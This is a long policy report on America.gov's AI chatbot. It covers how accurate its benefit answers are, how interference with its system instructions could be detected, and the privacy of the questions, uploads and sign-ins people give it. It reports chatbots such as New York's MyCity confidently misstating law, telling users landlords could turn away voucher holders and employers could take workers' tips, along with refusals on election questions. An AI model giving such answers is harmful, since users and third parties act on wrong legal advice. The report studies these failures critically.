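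Even a clear breach might have no consequence under these rules, because they mainly bind the companies that supply models. If GSA or the National Design Studio wrote the instruction that caused the refusals, Google and xAI would not have broken their contracts. OMB's memo lists customisable system instructions among the controls an agency may look for in a product. An agency may also ask a vendor for its system prompts and the types of output its filters restrict, and public-facing models may require more documentation. That information goes to the agency, and the memo doesn't oblige anyone to tell the public what changed. It only requires ways for agency staff to report biased output and for users to send feedback to the vendor. The memo will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

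### How users could tell a correction from interference

Someone who asked on Tuesday and again on Wednesday could see that the answer had gone, but not whether the operator had found a mistake or received a call from the White House. A public log would help by recording the time of each change, the old and new wording of the instruction, the reason, and the office that requested it. A genuine correction is easy to document, because the operator can name the error and the page that proves it. If an entry for 29 September had read "election results are out of scope", people could at least have asked why one page of the National Archives was out of scope and the rest were not.

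GSA could also label each reply with the model that wrote it, the time, and whether it came from a cache. This would take little effort, and it would have let reporters check two of Nesting's explanations within minutes.

The office that makes a change would usually write the log entry for it, and could leave out an embarrassing change or give a bland reason. Publishing every instruction would also help people get round the safeguards against abuse, although GSA could summarise the instructions for those safeguards and publish the rest in full. So outsiders would still need to test the site themselves by asking it the same set of paired questions every day.

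Users would have to ask each question many times to tell a real change from chance. If the chatbot refused a question one time in ten, it would still answer all of twenty attempts about 12% of the time, so a single refusal the next day would mean little. A jump from no refusals in twenty attempts to twenty would be hard to explain by chance. If that jump affected questions about the 2020 election but not 2016, users would have good reason to suspect interference, even if the log was blank.

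## Wrong answers about rules and benefits: evidence from other chatbots

The first testers of America.gov, including Gounder, barely covered benefits. But New York City and the United Kingdom have run chatbots that answer questions about rules and benefits, and researchers have asked current language models similar questions. This work provides some evidence of how often the answers are wrong and why.

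### Why eligibility questions are hard

The answer to "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I be eligible for SNAP?" depends first of all on the state. SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, often still called food stamps, helps Americans on low incomes buy food. *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals* (Willison, 2025) quotes Guarino, a benefits researcher, as saying that all applicants in Texas face a limit on their assets, while the vast majority in California do not. Someone in Houston may not know that states differ, and so would have no reason to mention Texas.

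The federal government funds SNAP, but states administer it, except in ten states where counties or regions do. Income thresholds, work requirements and renewal dates vary, so the same family can qualify in one state but not in another, according to Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests language models on SNAP questions. The programme is also going through its largest changes in decades.

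Personal details can also reverse an answer. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a client in California who wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from the income that counts for SNAP. Only elderly or disabled clients can do this. A person who asks only "Can I deduct my bus fare to the hospital?" has left out their age and whether they are disabled, which the answer depends on. A language model tends to respond with the general rule, because most of the text it learned from states general rules and mentions exceptions later or not at all.

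AI answers can also be out of date. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) reports an example from Britain's Department for Business and Trade. When someone asks Google what it costs to set up a charity, the AI summary at the top of the results gives £13 for an online application. The fee for incorporating a company online has been £100 since 1 February 2026, so the summary probably drew on an older page. Even the correct fee applies only to charities set up as companies, which many small charities are not, so the user would also have to know to specify the type of charity.

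Sometimes the rule isn't public. One of Vals AI's test questions is how long unused SNAP money stays on a person's card in Missouri after they stop being eligible. States may remove the money either after the card has gone unused for about nine months or about nine months after each deposit, even if the person has used the card. According to the experts' notes for the question, Missouri does the latter. The model in the published sample searched but could not confirm which rule Missouri uses, because the state keeps its policy memos behind a password. It advised spending each deposit within nine months, which is safe under either rule. That is probably as good an answer as an outsider can give. America.gov, which is advertised as answering only from official websites, would not be able to read the memos either, and a less careful model might just guess which rule applies.

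### An invented case: COBRA and Medicare Part B

In a hypothetical case, a 67-year-old woman retires on 31 January 2025, more than a year before America.gov opened. She has not signed up for Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care under the federal health insurance program for older people. She was allowed to delay while she worked because her employer's plan covered her. She now keeps that plan at her own cost under COBRA, a federal law that generally lets former employees do so for 18 months. She asks a chatbot other than America.gov whether she can keep delaying Part B without a penalty, and it wrongly tells her that she can.

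According to Medicare.gov's page *COBRA coverage*, she can join Part B without a penalty only within eight months of leaving work, and taking COBRA doesn't extend that period. The Social Security Administration, which handles enrolment, does not count COBRA as coverage based on current employment.

A model could easily reach this wrong answer by combining two true statements: people with an employer's plan can often delay Part B, and COBRA lets people keep their employer's plan. These statements leave out the requirement that the employment be current. The employer's plan protects her only while she, or her husband if the plan is his, still has the job, and her insurance card would not show that this protection had ended.

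Her penalty-free period for joining Part B ends on 30 September 2025. She doesn't realize this until her COBRA coverage runs out on 31 July 2026 and she tries to join. She then has to wait for the yearly sign-up period, which runs from January to March. She signs up in January 2027, and her coverage starts on 1 February, after six months with no insurance for doctors' bills.

The penalty is 10% of the standard premium for each full 12 months of delay. Under *§ 408.24 Individuals who enrolled or reenrolled before April 1, 1981* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the delay runs from the end of a person's first enrolment period to the end of the month in which they enrol, excluding months when they had coverage through a current job. Her delay runs from February 2025 to January 2027, which is 24 months, so she owes 20%.

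The standard Part B premium will be $209.40 a month in 2027, up from $202.90 in 2026, according to CMS's *2027 Medicare Parts A & B Premiums and Deductibles* (2026), a fact sheet from the agency that runs Medicare. Assuming her income is no more than $112,000, above which people pay extra, her monthly premium will be:

$209.40 + (0.20 × $209.40) = $209.40 + $41.88 = $251.28

Medicare rounds this to $251.30. She will pay about $500 a year more than she needed to for as long as she has Part B, which for most people is the rest of their lives. Over 20 years that comes to roughly $10,000 if the premium stays the same, and more if it rises, because the penalty rises with it. In Medicare's example in *Avoid late enrollment penalties*, the same two-year delay results in a premium of $243.50 a month for 2026.

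When someone is eligible for Medicare but hasn't enrolled, COBRA may pay only a small part of their medical bills, so one operation in 2026 could cost her more than decades of penalties.

If she had retired one month later and still signed up in January 2027, the count would have been 23 months and the penalty 10%. To warn her properly, a chatbot would have needed the month she stopped work, her age, whether anyone in her household was still employed, and the rules on exemptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Part B* lists some international volunteers and people who have received "equitable relief" among those exempt from the penalty. Medicare.gov refers people to a state programme that gives free, personal help with the decision, and a good chatbot would probably do the same.

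She followed the answer for a year and a half before anything went wrong. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that studies how people use data, warns that misinformation about public services can have "severe, negative, likely invisible ramifications" for the person who asked. A user in her position would not have complained and might well have rated the reply as helpful, so an operator could learn little about errors of this kind from user ratings or a low number of complaints.

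### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City released its chatbot in the autumn of 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams, to help business owners easily check city rules. It ran on Microsoft's cloud platform and was part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services. In 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it with questions about housing, pay and payments.

Several answers misstated the law. The chatbot suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, which are federal rent subsidies, and that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. It told users they could refuse cash, which the city had outlawed in 2020. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), which looks back on the tests.

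Most of these errors would have hurt someone other than the person who asked. A landlord who believed the answer about vouchers would have turned away a tenant who had never used the chatbot and would never learn why, whereas the retiree with COBRA eventually discovers the error.

City officials had foreseen the danger. In a recorded panel discussion, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, mentioned a lawsuit against Air Canada after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024), adding that the city couldn't risk losing that kind of trust "even one time".

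After the first report, Adams defended the chatbot and promised that the city would find and fix the problems. The city improved some of the answers, seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, and added a notice telling users not to treat the replies as legal or professional advice. Visitors later had to accept the tool's limitations before using it. The warning is honest, but it isn't much use to a shop owner who turned to the chatbot because the rules were too hard to follow.

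In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and cited it as a way to save money while explaining a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a note that its "beta test has ended".

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for MyCity, and reporters' tests can't be used to estimate one because the reporters were looking for failures. The language models of 2023 were also far weaker than today's, and a current model with the same city pages would probably give the correct minimum wage. The city's handling of the tool is more relevant to current chatbots. The city released it without a published measure of accuracy, learned of serious errors from journalists, and left it online for nearly two more years.

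### GOV.UK Chat

The British government moved more slowly with its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, and measured more. The chatbot answers questions from the guidance on GOV.UK, the central government website. In *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the Government Digital Service, which runs the site, acknowledged problems with accuracy and reliability and kept working on the chatbot. Two public pilots followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in the GOV.UK phone app.

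The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools marked the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met all the standards of GOV.UK's published content. Many of the failures answered only part of the question. The share of answers containing a false statement is therefore presumably well below 10%, though the service doesn't give a figure.

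The team also found that the chatbot sometimes gave no answer because a question was ambiguous, so they enabled it to ask the user a clarifying question. It now answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the questions it answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get a fully accurate reply (0.88 × 0.90), about 9% get a wrong or incomplete one, and 12% get none. For a question about benefits, no answer is often better than a wrong or incomplete one, since the person will usually look elsewhere.

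In a survey of the app pilot, 73% of the 45 respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied with it. With so few responses, the true satisfaction rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%, even if the respondents were typical users.

Trendall (2026) reports in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the service also switched the chatbot from the technology behind ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude before the launch. The introductory screens now tell users what the chatbot covers, that they should check its answers, and how the service uses their conversations. The team accepted slower replies, averaging 10.7 seconds, to improve accuracy.

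The chatbot became available in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May. Between those dates, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and benefits. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) says the chatbot performed at the same level as in the pilot but gives no new accuracy figure. The Government Digital Service does not seem to have published one since.

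Critics found errors within days. Horton (2026) reports in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*, citing The Times, that tax expert Dan Neidle claimed the chatbot gave misleading answers about capital gains tax and about who earns too much for tax-free childcare. His examples and the 90% figure can both be right, since a tax expert will go straight to the difficult questions.

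Accuracy may be harder to achieve for America.gov than for GOV.UK Chat. The British tool draws on 80,000 pages of guidance that follow one set of publishing standards, while America.gov is supposed to cover thousands of websites from many agencies, and much of what Americans ask about depends on state rules. But the British team started with models from 2023 and improved the score by 14 points, and GSA could start with better models. GSA could also publish a comparable figure, as the British team did two months before its official launch.

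### Current models on benefit questions

Older tests of language models on benefits are mainly of historical interest because the field has moved so quickly. In the Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute experiment with AI*, Georgetown University researchers gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the official SNAP and Medicaid policy documents of seven states (Medicaid is public health insurance for people on low incomes). They also tried ordinary web chatbots, which had mixed results and often risked giving wrong information in a confident tone.

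In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, published with Propel, a company that makes an app for people on benefits, Guarino put the question about $10,000 in the bank to about 45 models from the major AI companies. The newer models did markedly better and were more likely to explain that the answer depends on the state and the household. One question can't measure a model's overall accuracy, but it makes the trend easy to see.

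In a much larger British study, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) generated more than 22,000 questions and reference answers from the text of GOV.UK. Computer Weekly reported in *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* that popular models could not give reliable information about services such as health, taxes and benefits. The Open Data Institute, which led the work, reported high levels of inconsistency and recommended that chatbots stay close to authoritative sources, as America.gov sets out to do.

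The format of a test's questions makes a large difference to a model's score. *Healthy LLMs?* tested 24 models in 2025 on more than 8,000 questions about British public health guidance. On multiple-choice questions, the best models of the time, such as GPT-4.5, scored above 90% and beat people who had done a quick web search. All did worse when they had to write the answer themselves. Because chatbots write their answers, a multiple-choice score probably overstates how well a model would do on a site like America.gov.

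Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, runs the most detailed current test. Its benchmark has 459 SNAP questions covering all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands, and the published scores use 230 of them. SNAP experts checked the marking scheme for each question, which lists about seven points a reliable answer should cover. The tested model can search the web and exchange messages with a second AI model that simulates the person asking. A third model then marks the result.

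On 12 October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 69.8% and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 65.6%. America.gov uses models from these two companies, but not necessarily these versions.

These percentages are the share of marking points that a model met, not the share of answers that were right. A score of 77% could mean that nearly every answer leaves out a point or two, or that three quarters are perfect and the rest are useless. An answer can also miss a point and still be true and useful. For the Missouri question, for example, one point was a warning that large balances attract thieves. The model that marked the answers agreed with human experts only 80.6% of the time. When they disagreed, the model was about twice as likely to fail something the expert had passed as to pass something the expert had failed, so the true scores may be a few percentage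 points higher.

Vals AI concludes that nothing in its results suggests people should trust AI with benefits guidance. That conclusion is slightly stronger than its scores support, because they don't show how many answers would lead someone to lose money. Consistent with the examples above, models did worse when the answer depended on a local office's procedures, the law had changed recently with little public discussion, or several rules applied at once. On 43 questions about income, the models tested scored 55% on average.

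In Vals AI's benchmark study, first published in June, models averaged 28.2% when they had to answer from memory in a single reply. Web search alone raised this to 32.7%, conversation alone to 52.7%, and the two together to 58.4%. Vals AI compares the gain from conversation to a good interview by a caseworker. If that comparison is right, America.gov would gain more from asking users about their circumstances than from searching more pages. The site encourages users to supply those details themselves, which helps only people who already know which details matter.

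There are reasons to doubt the size of that effect. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which Vals AI has since archived, conversation added 7.6 points and web search 6.9, so the large gap between them in the later version depends on how the company set up or marked the test. In the published sample, the simulated user asked most of the follow-up questions. Unlike a real claimant, it had been given points from the marking scheme, such as the notice period before a state removes money, and its questions gave the tested model a second chance to mention them.

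The models in this benchmark also took much longer to answer than a public chatbot could. Gemini 4 Argon took 26 minutes per question, and Claude Opus 5 took 30. A faster model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 65.3% in a little over three minutes, still about 19 times as long as GOV.UK Chat takes. A chatbot that has to reply within seconds may do worse than these scores suggest, unless a well-organised collection of official pages saves it most of the searching.

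### The comparison with human advisers

These figures are good or bad only in comparison with what people would otherwise have got. That might be an answer from a helpline clerk, a caseworker or a relative, who can also be wrong about benefits, or no answer at all. Phone waits at state SNAP offices routinely exceed an hour, according to Vals AI, and some callers will give up.

Between May and July 2025, Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles a test of 45 multiple-choice questions on California's SNAP rules. The caseworkers had about four years of experience on average, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a suggested answer, supposedly from a chatbot, beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong.

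| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 53–73% correct | 57% |
| 80–93% correct | 73% |
| 96–100% correct | 76% |

The experienced caseworkers scored 49%, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from random guessing. Their score is weak evidence of how often they give clients bad advice, because the researchers built the questions around mistakes that government eligibility workers are known to make. The caseworkers said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work, in which they normally cover a dozen or more programmes and can consult a manual or a colleague.

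A real chatbot that the company Nava built for Los Angeles caseworkers scored 85% on the same questions. So a specialised chatbot can answer hard, rule-based questions more accurately than experienced people working from memory. It may not beat the staff of an official helpline, who deal with fewer programmes and can often see the caller's record. The multiple-choice format also probably makes the chatbot look more accurate than it is.

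The experiment also suggests that people can't be relied on to catch a chatbot's mistakes. On the questions that caseworkers found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two thirds, so many of them gave up an answer they would have got right alone. They also resisted good suggestions. On the hardest questions, they got only 65% right when every suggestion was correct, compared with 22% unaided. A retiree who sees the word COBRA for the first time is unlikely to be better than a trained caseworker at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

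### One per cent of 100 million

A chatbot could be more accurate than most human advisers and still mislead many people. Suppose, for illustration, that America.gov answers 100 million questions and gets 1% of them, or one million, wrong. Most of those answers would do little harm, because the question is trivial or the person checks. But if one in ten concerned money or a deadline, and one in ten of those people acted on the answer without checking, 10,000 people would be worse off. At GOV.UK Chat's measured rate of 10%, there would be ten million wrong answers instead of one million, although many of them would be incomplete rather than false.

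If human advisers would have got 3% of the same questions wrong (another invented figure), the chatbot would have prevented two million errors. This is the best argument for a service like America.gov, and it holds even if the chatbot makes some mistakes.

However, a clerk who misunderstands COBRA misleads only the callers who reach that clerk, and another clerk may get it right. A chatbot with the same misunderstanding could give the wrong answer to most of the retirees who ask, in every state, until someone notices. The operator can then correct it for everyone in an afternoon, which is much faster than retraining thousands of clerks.

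## What happens to the questions and documents people enter

The retiree in the COBRA example could have gotten a better answer by telling the chatbot more about herself. But personal details make it easier to identify the person asking, so it matters who receives the text and whether anyone keeps it.

### What the government has promised

At the launch, Gebbia promised that visitors would not need an account and that the site would not track them. Promises of no web tracking and no saved conversations also appear on the privacy page, according to Bureaucracy Times, which cites Robles's *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (2026).

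Anyone can check the first promise by opening the site and typing a question. Oberoi adds that users don't have to identify themselves. That promise covers only what the site asks for, so it doesn't apply to information people volunteer.

"Web tracking" usually means cookies and analytics programs that recognise a browser from one page or visit to the next. A promise to use none is strict by federal standards. Digital.gov, another GSA site, uses Google Analytics and cookies that last between visits, according to its *Policies* page. OMB has allowed such tools since 2010 if agencies are open about them, as *USA.gov privacy and security policies* explains. An outsider with some technical skill can partly test the promise by checking what the site loads and stores in a browser.

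The promise may not cover ordinary server logs. A web server needs a visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to send a reply. The privacy policy of the U.S. DOGE Service, another White House office, lists the IP address, the time of the visit and the type of browser among the data its servers automatically store. America.gov may store less. But a log of addresses and times, without text or cookies, would arguably break none of the promises, even though an internet provider can often match an address to a subscriber.

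Some critics distrust the promise of no tracking because of the National Design Studio's earlier work. In June 2026, The Guardian reported that the studio had put visitor-tracking software on important federal websites, according to a summary on the news-sharing site Drudge Retort, *Redesign of US Government Websites Stokes Surveillance Fears* (2026). AltNDS, a research project critical of the studio, describes session recording that captured text people had typed and then deleted on its website, *Tracking the National Design Studio*. According to AltNDS, the tracking software disappeared soon after The Guardian sent questions to the White House. AltNDS also acknowledges that no court has found that the studio broke privacy law. The tracking was on other sites, before America.gov opened, and the studio may have promised no tracking here because of the criticism, but the earlier tracking is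 still a reason to test the promise from time to time.

The promise not to save conversations is the most valuable of the three and the hardest to check. The chatbot could keep this promise and still answer follow-up questions, because a browser can hold the earlier messages and resend them with each new question. America.gov's stated policy offers more privacy than that of Britain's chatbot, which keeps much more information. The *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* tells users that a code linked to their sign-in groups their questions into a history and lets the service track how they use it.

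But "saved" can mean several things. A program that crashes may write the text it was handling to an error log. The site may also keep the question and reply when a user rates a reply, because developers can learn little from the rating alone. It is also unclear whether an uploaded PDF counts as part of the conversation, and whether the promise binds the companies that supply the models.

Users can't settle such questions for themselves. Groot and Coristine (2026), two members of the studio that built the site, wrote in *Introducing Rampart* that "AI privacy guarantees are almost impossible to verify" because a new version of the software might start logging personal information by accident. They were writing about AI vendors in general, but the point applies equally to America.gov.

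None of the promises covers the visitor's own device. A Washington Post review, described in the Daily Herald, found a dozen court cases in two years with chatbot transcripts cited in the public record. Many of the transcripts came from searches of users' devices. Even if the government keeps nothing, someone who uses America.gov on a library computer may leave a downloaded letter on that computer.

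### An invented case: the letter about an overpayment

A document uploaded to America.gov can identify a person who has not signed in and has no cookie from the site in his browser. Suppose a man gets a letter from the Social Security Administration saying it overpaid him and wants the money back. He doesn't understand it, so he uploads the PDF and asks what to do. The first page has his name, address, claim number and the amount he owes, so anyone who can read the upload can identify him and see his debt.

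The claim number on an older Social Security letter may be the person's Social Security number with a letter added. Later pages of the letter may name a wife or child who has never used the site.

He could be identifiable even if he typed his question and left out his name. Suppose he gives his date of birth and his ZIP code, which has 10,000 residents with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years, or about 29,200 days. The chance that none of the other 9,999 residents shares his date of birth is:

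(1 − 1/29,200)^9,999 ≈ 0.71

So there is a 71% chance that these two details fit only him. If the question also reveals his sex, and half the residents are men, the chance rises to about 84%. Real populations are not spread so evenly, but the calculation shows that two or three details can be enough to identify someone.

To identify who typed the question, someone would also need a list of residents with their dates of birth. Government agencies hold such lists, and criminals can often buy them after a data breach. Most people who read the chatbot's traffic to fix a fault would have neither the list nor any interest in using one. The letter is much riskier than the typed question because it identifies the person without such a list.

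### Details the chatbot needs

The site's advice to give "dates, state, and circumstances", which Scribner quoted, helps the chatbot answer accurately. The man in Ohio should say which benefit he receives and when the letter arrived, because his deadline to appeal depends on that date. His name, street and claim number would not improve the answer, since the present chatbot cannot look up his case. But uploading the whole letter is easier than picking out the parts that matter, especially for someone who doesn't understand it.

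Research suggests that strong models can do without many personal details. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) tested nine models on ordinary conversations and on legal and medical questions. With GPT-5, 85.7% of the personal details could be redacted without making the answers worse, compared with 19.3% for a very small model. The share might well be lower for questions about benefits, which the study did not cover, because a single date can reverse the answer. The study also found that models are poor at predicting which details they need and tend to leave too many in, so the chatbot itself may be a bad judge of what to remove.

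The studio built a tool for this problem, Rampart, and released it in June 2026. It removes personal information in the browser before a message is sent. One layer uses fixed rules to find information with a set format, such as Social Security numbers. The other is a small language model that looks for names and street addresses. The filter replaces each item with a label and can put the real name back into the reply on the user's device. According to its model card, National Design Studio's *Rampart*, the filter leaves in dates, ages, incomes, cities, states and ZIP codes because assistants need some of them to judge eligibility. These are close to the details America.gov asks for.

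In the studio's test on 30,000 messages in seven languages, Rampart caught 98.4% of private items. If it caught each item independently at that rate, a letter with ten of them would have about a 15% chance of leaking at least one. Rampart is weaker on government IDs such as claim numbers. Groot and Coristine write that the fixed rules handle these IDs, but according to the model card, the rules don't cover them and the small model catches only about 68%, so roughly one in three would get through. In a separate test, Rampart caught only about 14% of names written in non-Latin scripts such as Korean or Arabic. It also isn't meant to catch combinations of details that together identify someone, such as a rare disease and a ZIP code.

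Even so, a filter like this would protect users much better than a warning not to type personal information, but it is not confirmed that America.gov uses one. If it does, the browser would also have to extract and filter a PDF's text before uploading anything, and spoken questions would need similar treatment. Until GSA explains what the site does, the man in Ohio would be wise to type the relevant sentences of his letter rather than upload it.

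### Cached answers and unsaved conversations

Caching replies for up to two hours is compatible with a promise to save no conversations if the site stores only general questions and their answers. For example, it could keep the reply to "How do I replace my Social Security card?" without recording who asked, from which address, or what they asked next. Thousands of people type that question, so the stored copy reveals nothing about any of them.

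The simplest safe design would cache replies only to the questions that the site itself suggests. A broader design could cache a reply after, say, 20 separate visitors had typed the same words, but never a reply to a follow-up or to a message with an attachment. To count the visitors without keeping their questions, the site could turn each question into a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same wording. This protection is imperfect because someone who guesses a question can compute its hash and look for a match, though guessing a common question reveals little.

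If the cache instead stored every message, the Ohio man's question could sit on a server for up to two hours, along with a reply that repeats the amount he owes. Some caches match questions by meaning instead of exact wording. With one of those, another person with a similar overpayment might receive his reply, with his dates in it. That would expose his details and give the second person the wrong deadline. GSA could rule this out by publishing one sentence on what it caches.

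The promise not to save conversations also makes it harder to improve the chatbot, since developers usually find mistakes by reading real questions. GSA could compromise by counting topics as the questions arrive and keeping only the totals. It would then know, for example, how many people asked about overpayments, but not how many of them got a wrong answer.

### What Google and xAI may receive

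When the man uploads his letter, his browser encrypts it and sends it to the site's servers. Traffic to busy sites often passes first through a network company that blocks attacks and may decrypt the traffic to do so. GSA operates the site, but a commercial hosting company may own the servers. GSA's software then extracts the letter's text and sends it to Gemini or Grok, or to both if one model checks the other's answers.

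A model's developer does not always see what people enter, because a cloud company can run a copy of the model for a customer without sharing the text with the developer. If Google and xAI run the models for America.gov on their own servers, they must receive the text and hold it for at least the seconds it takes to answer. They would normally see the request as coming from GSA's server, not from the user's home connection. This helps hide the identity of someone who asks how to change an address, but not of someone who enters a letter with their name on it.

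How long the companies can keep the text, and whether they can train on it, depends on their contracts with the government, not on the privacy policies for the Gemini app and Grok's consumer service. The Daily Herald notes that consumer terms may not apply to business agreements, and that OpenAI and Anthropic let some business customers have their data deleted immediately. Those two companies don't supply America.gov, but their business terms show how much a contract can differ from a public privacy policy.

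On USAi, GSA's AI platform for federal staff, the model vendors have no access to prompts or uploaded files, according to GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*. It would be odd for GSA to protect federal employees' information better than the public's, so similar terms for America.gov seem likely, but they are not confirmed. The launch reports by Scribner and Oberoi name the companies but don't describe the contracts.

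OMB's April 2025 memo on buying AI also told agencies to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public agency data without the agency's consent. A visitor's letter probably counts as agency data once GSA has received it, but a contract could make this clear by explicitly including visitors' questions and uploads. The contract should also address the copies that some AI companies keep for a few weeks to detect abuse, because a ban on training would not by itself prevent those copies, and a court could order a company to hand them over.

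### What privacy law requires

The Privacy Act of 1974 lets people see and correct certain records that federal agencies hold about them, and limits who the agencies can share those records with. Most of these protections apply only to records in a "system of records", which is a group of records that an agency controls and searches by a person's name or another identifier, such as a claim number. To decide whether a group of records qualifies, courts have generally asked whether the agency actually looks people up this way, not whether its software could.

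If GSA saves no conversations, it has no records of them to retrieve. If it instead kept every message for a month, in order of arrival, and opened the file only to investigate faults, the file would probably still not be a system of records, even though it contained the man's letter and name. He would then have no right under the Act to see or correct the copy. If staff began to routinely search the file by claim number, it would become a system of records, and GSA would have to publish a notice about it in the Federal Register. Once people sign in with Login.gov, agencies will be much more likely to retrieve information by name.

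Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 separately requires a privacy impact assessment, a published analysis of what personal information a system collects, why, and how the agency protects it. The Department of the Treasury's *Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026), an assessment of a chatbot, explains that Treasury offices must complete one before they develop or buy a system that collects, maintains or disseminates personally identifiable information. Collection alone is enough, so a chatbot that takes in a letter with someone's name in it, answers and deletes the letter may need an assessment even though it keeps nothing that the Privacy Act would cover.

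GSA could argue that the Act does not require an assessment. OMB's 2003 guidance on the Act, which Treasury's assessment cites, exempts public websites where people can contact the operator only to give feedback or ask for more information. An anonymous question box somewhat resembles this, but the exemption was written when such contact meant an email to the webmaster. America.gov invites people to describe their circumstances and upload letters from agencies, and may pass both to outside companies. The better reading of the law seems to be that it requires an assessment. Even if it does not, an assessment would be useful because it could answer most of the open questions about logs, caches, ratings and vendors.

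Before America.gov opened, AltNDS reported that none of the twelve studio programmes it had examined had a privacy impact assessment or system of records notice. This does not show whether GSA has completed either document for America.gov. GSA publishes its privacy impact assessments on its website, and an assessment of a larger GSA system could cover the chatbot without having America.gov in its title.

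AltNDS also questions whether the studio has to follow these laws. Offices close to the president are generally exempt from the Privacy Act if they only advise him and have no real authority of their own, but no court has decided whether the studio fits that description. The question matters less for America.gov than for sites the studio runs itself, because GSA operates America.gov and is plainly an agency. It would still matter for America.gov if studio staff could read visitors' messages on systems that GSA does not control.

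An assessment would not necessarily cover every risk that comes with AI. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (March 2026) that OMB's instructions to agencies on AI and privacy were incomplete. Experts convened by GAO warned, among other things, that AI can expose sensitive information in the data behind it.

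Federal law also limits what agencies can delete, because they must keep official records for set periods. The National Archives issued guidance in August 2026 on when AI material counts as a record. According to Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, an agency's use of AI does not automatically create a record, and no single rule covers all cases. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reported that uses for "personal convenience" fall outside the retention rules. That description fits an official using AI to tidy up an email better than a government service answering the public. If GSA decided that some of the chatbot's answers were official records, it would have to keep them and change its promise to visitors.

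## Signing in with Login.gov and linking agency services

The version of America.gov planned for 2027 will ask people to sign in through Login.gov, because an agency must know who someone is before enrolling them in Medicare. The chatbot can answer questions without identifying the user. Critics worry that using one sign-in across the government would let officials see a person's dealings with many agencies together, even if each agency kept its own records.

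### From a question box to an account

FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026) describes the site as currently "mainly a switchboard". Mary Bati, the National Design Studio's chief information officer, described the next phase in an interview that FedScoop reported on 5 November. Someone looking for Medicare or Social Security would go to America.gov, sign in with Login.gov and find the available services. She called the connection with Login.gov "one of the biggest things" about this phase.

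Passport applications may be the first service with a sign-in. At the launch, Secretary of State Marco Rubio outlined an application that people would complete entirely on America.gov. Bati expects it to start in December 2026 and expects most Americans to be able to apply online by the end of 2027. Sign-in could therefore arrive a little before the date the site advertises.

Bati said that the White House, the studio and GSA "don't own" the services, and that America.gov is a "doorway" to systems the State Department runs. The studio will not decide who gets a passport, but it is unclear who will see the application. If America.gov only links to the State Department's systems, it collects little more than which service someone chose. If people fill in the form on America.gov, as Rubio's description suggests, their answers pass through systems that GSA operates. It is also unclear whether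 a language model would process those answers.

If a user signed in and gave permission, the chatbot could check when she left her job instead of relying on her to mention it. That might have spared the retiree with COBRA coverage her penalty. But her questions would then be linked to her name. Gebbia promised no tracking on a site that has no sign-in, and it is unclear whether the promise will cover people who sign in. GSA could avoid most of this problem by keeping the chat anonymous and asking for a sign-in only when an application begins.

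### What the order and OMB's memo require

Section 4(b) of the America.gov order makes Login.gov the site's sign-in service, and section 5(b)(iii) requires every agency to finish connecting its own services to Login.gov. Section 2(c) contains the assurance that this will not produce a "centralized Federal system of records" on Americans.

Bureaucracy Times, which quotes these provisions, also describes a plan that Mehmet Oz, head of the Medicare agency CMS, presented at the launch. People would verify their identity with Login.gov, then share the result with the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Social Security Administration and CMS. As described, the plan covers proof of identity, not medical or benefit records.

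OMB's *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (M-26-18), issued on 31 August 2026, sets out the detailed rules. It distinguishes authentication, which checks that the person signing in is the one who opened the account, from identity verification, which checks that this person is who they claim to be. For many services, an account with only an email address, a password and a second factor is enough, although it doesn't verify the holder's identity.

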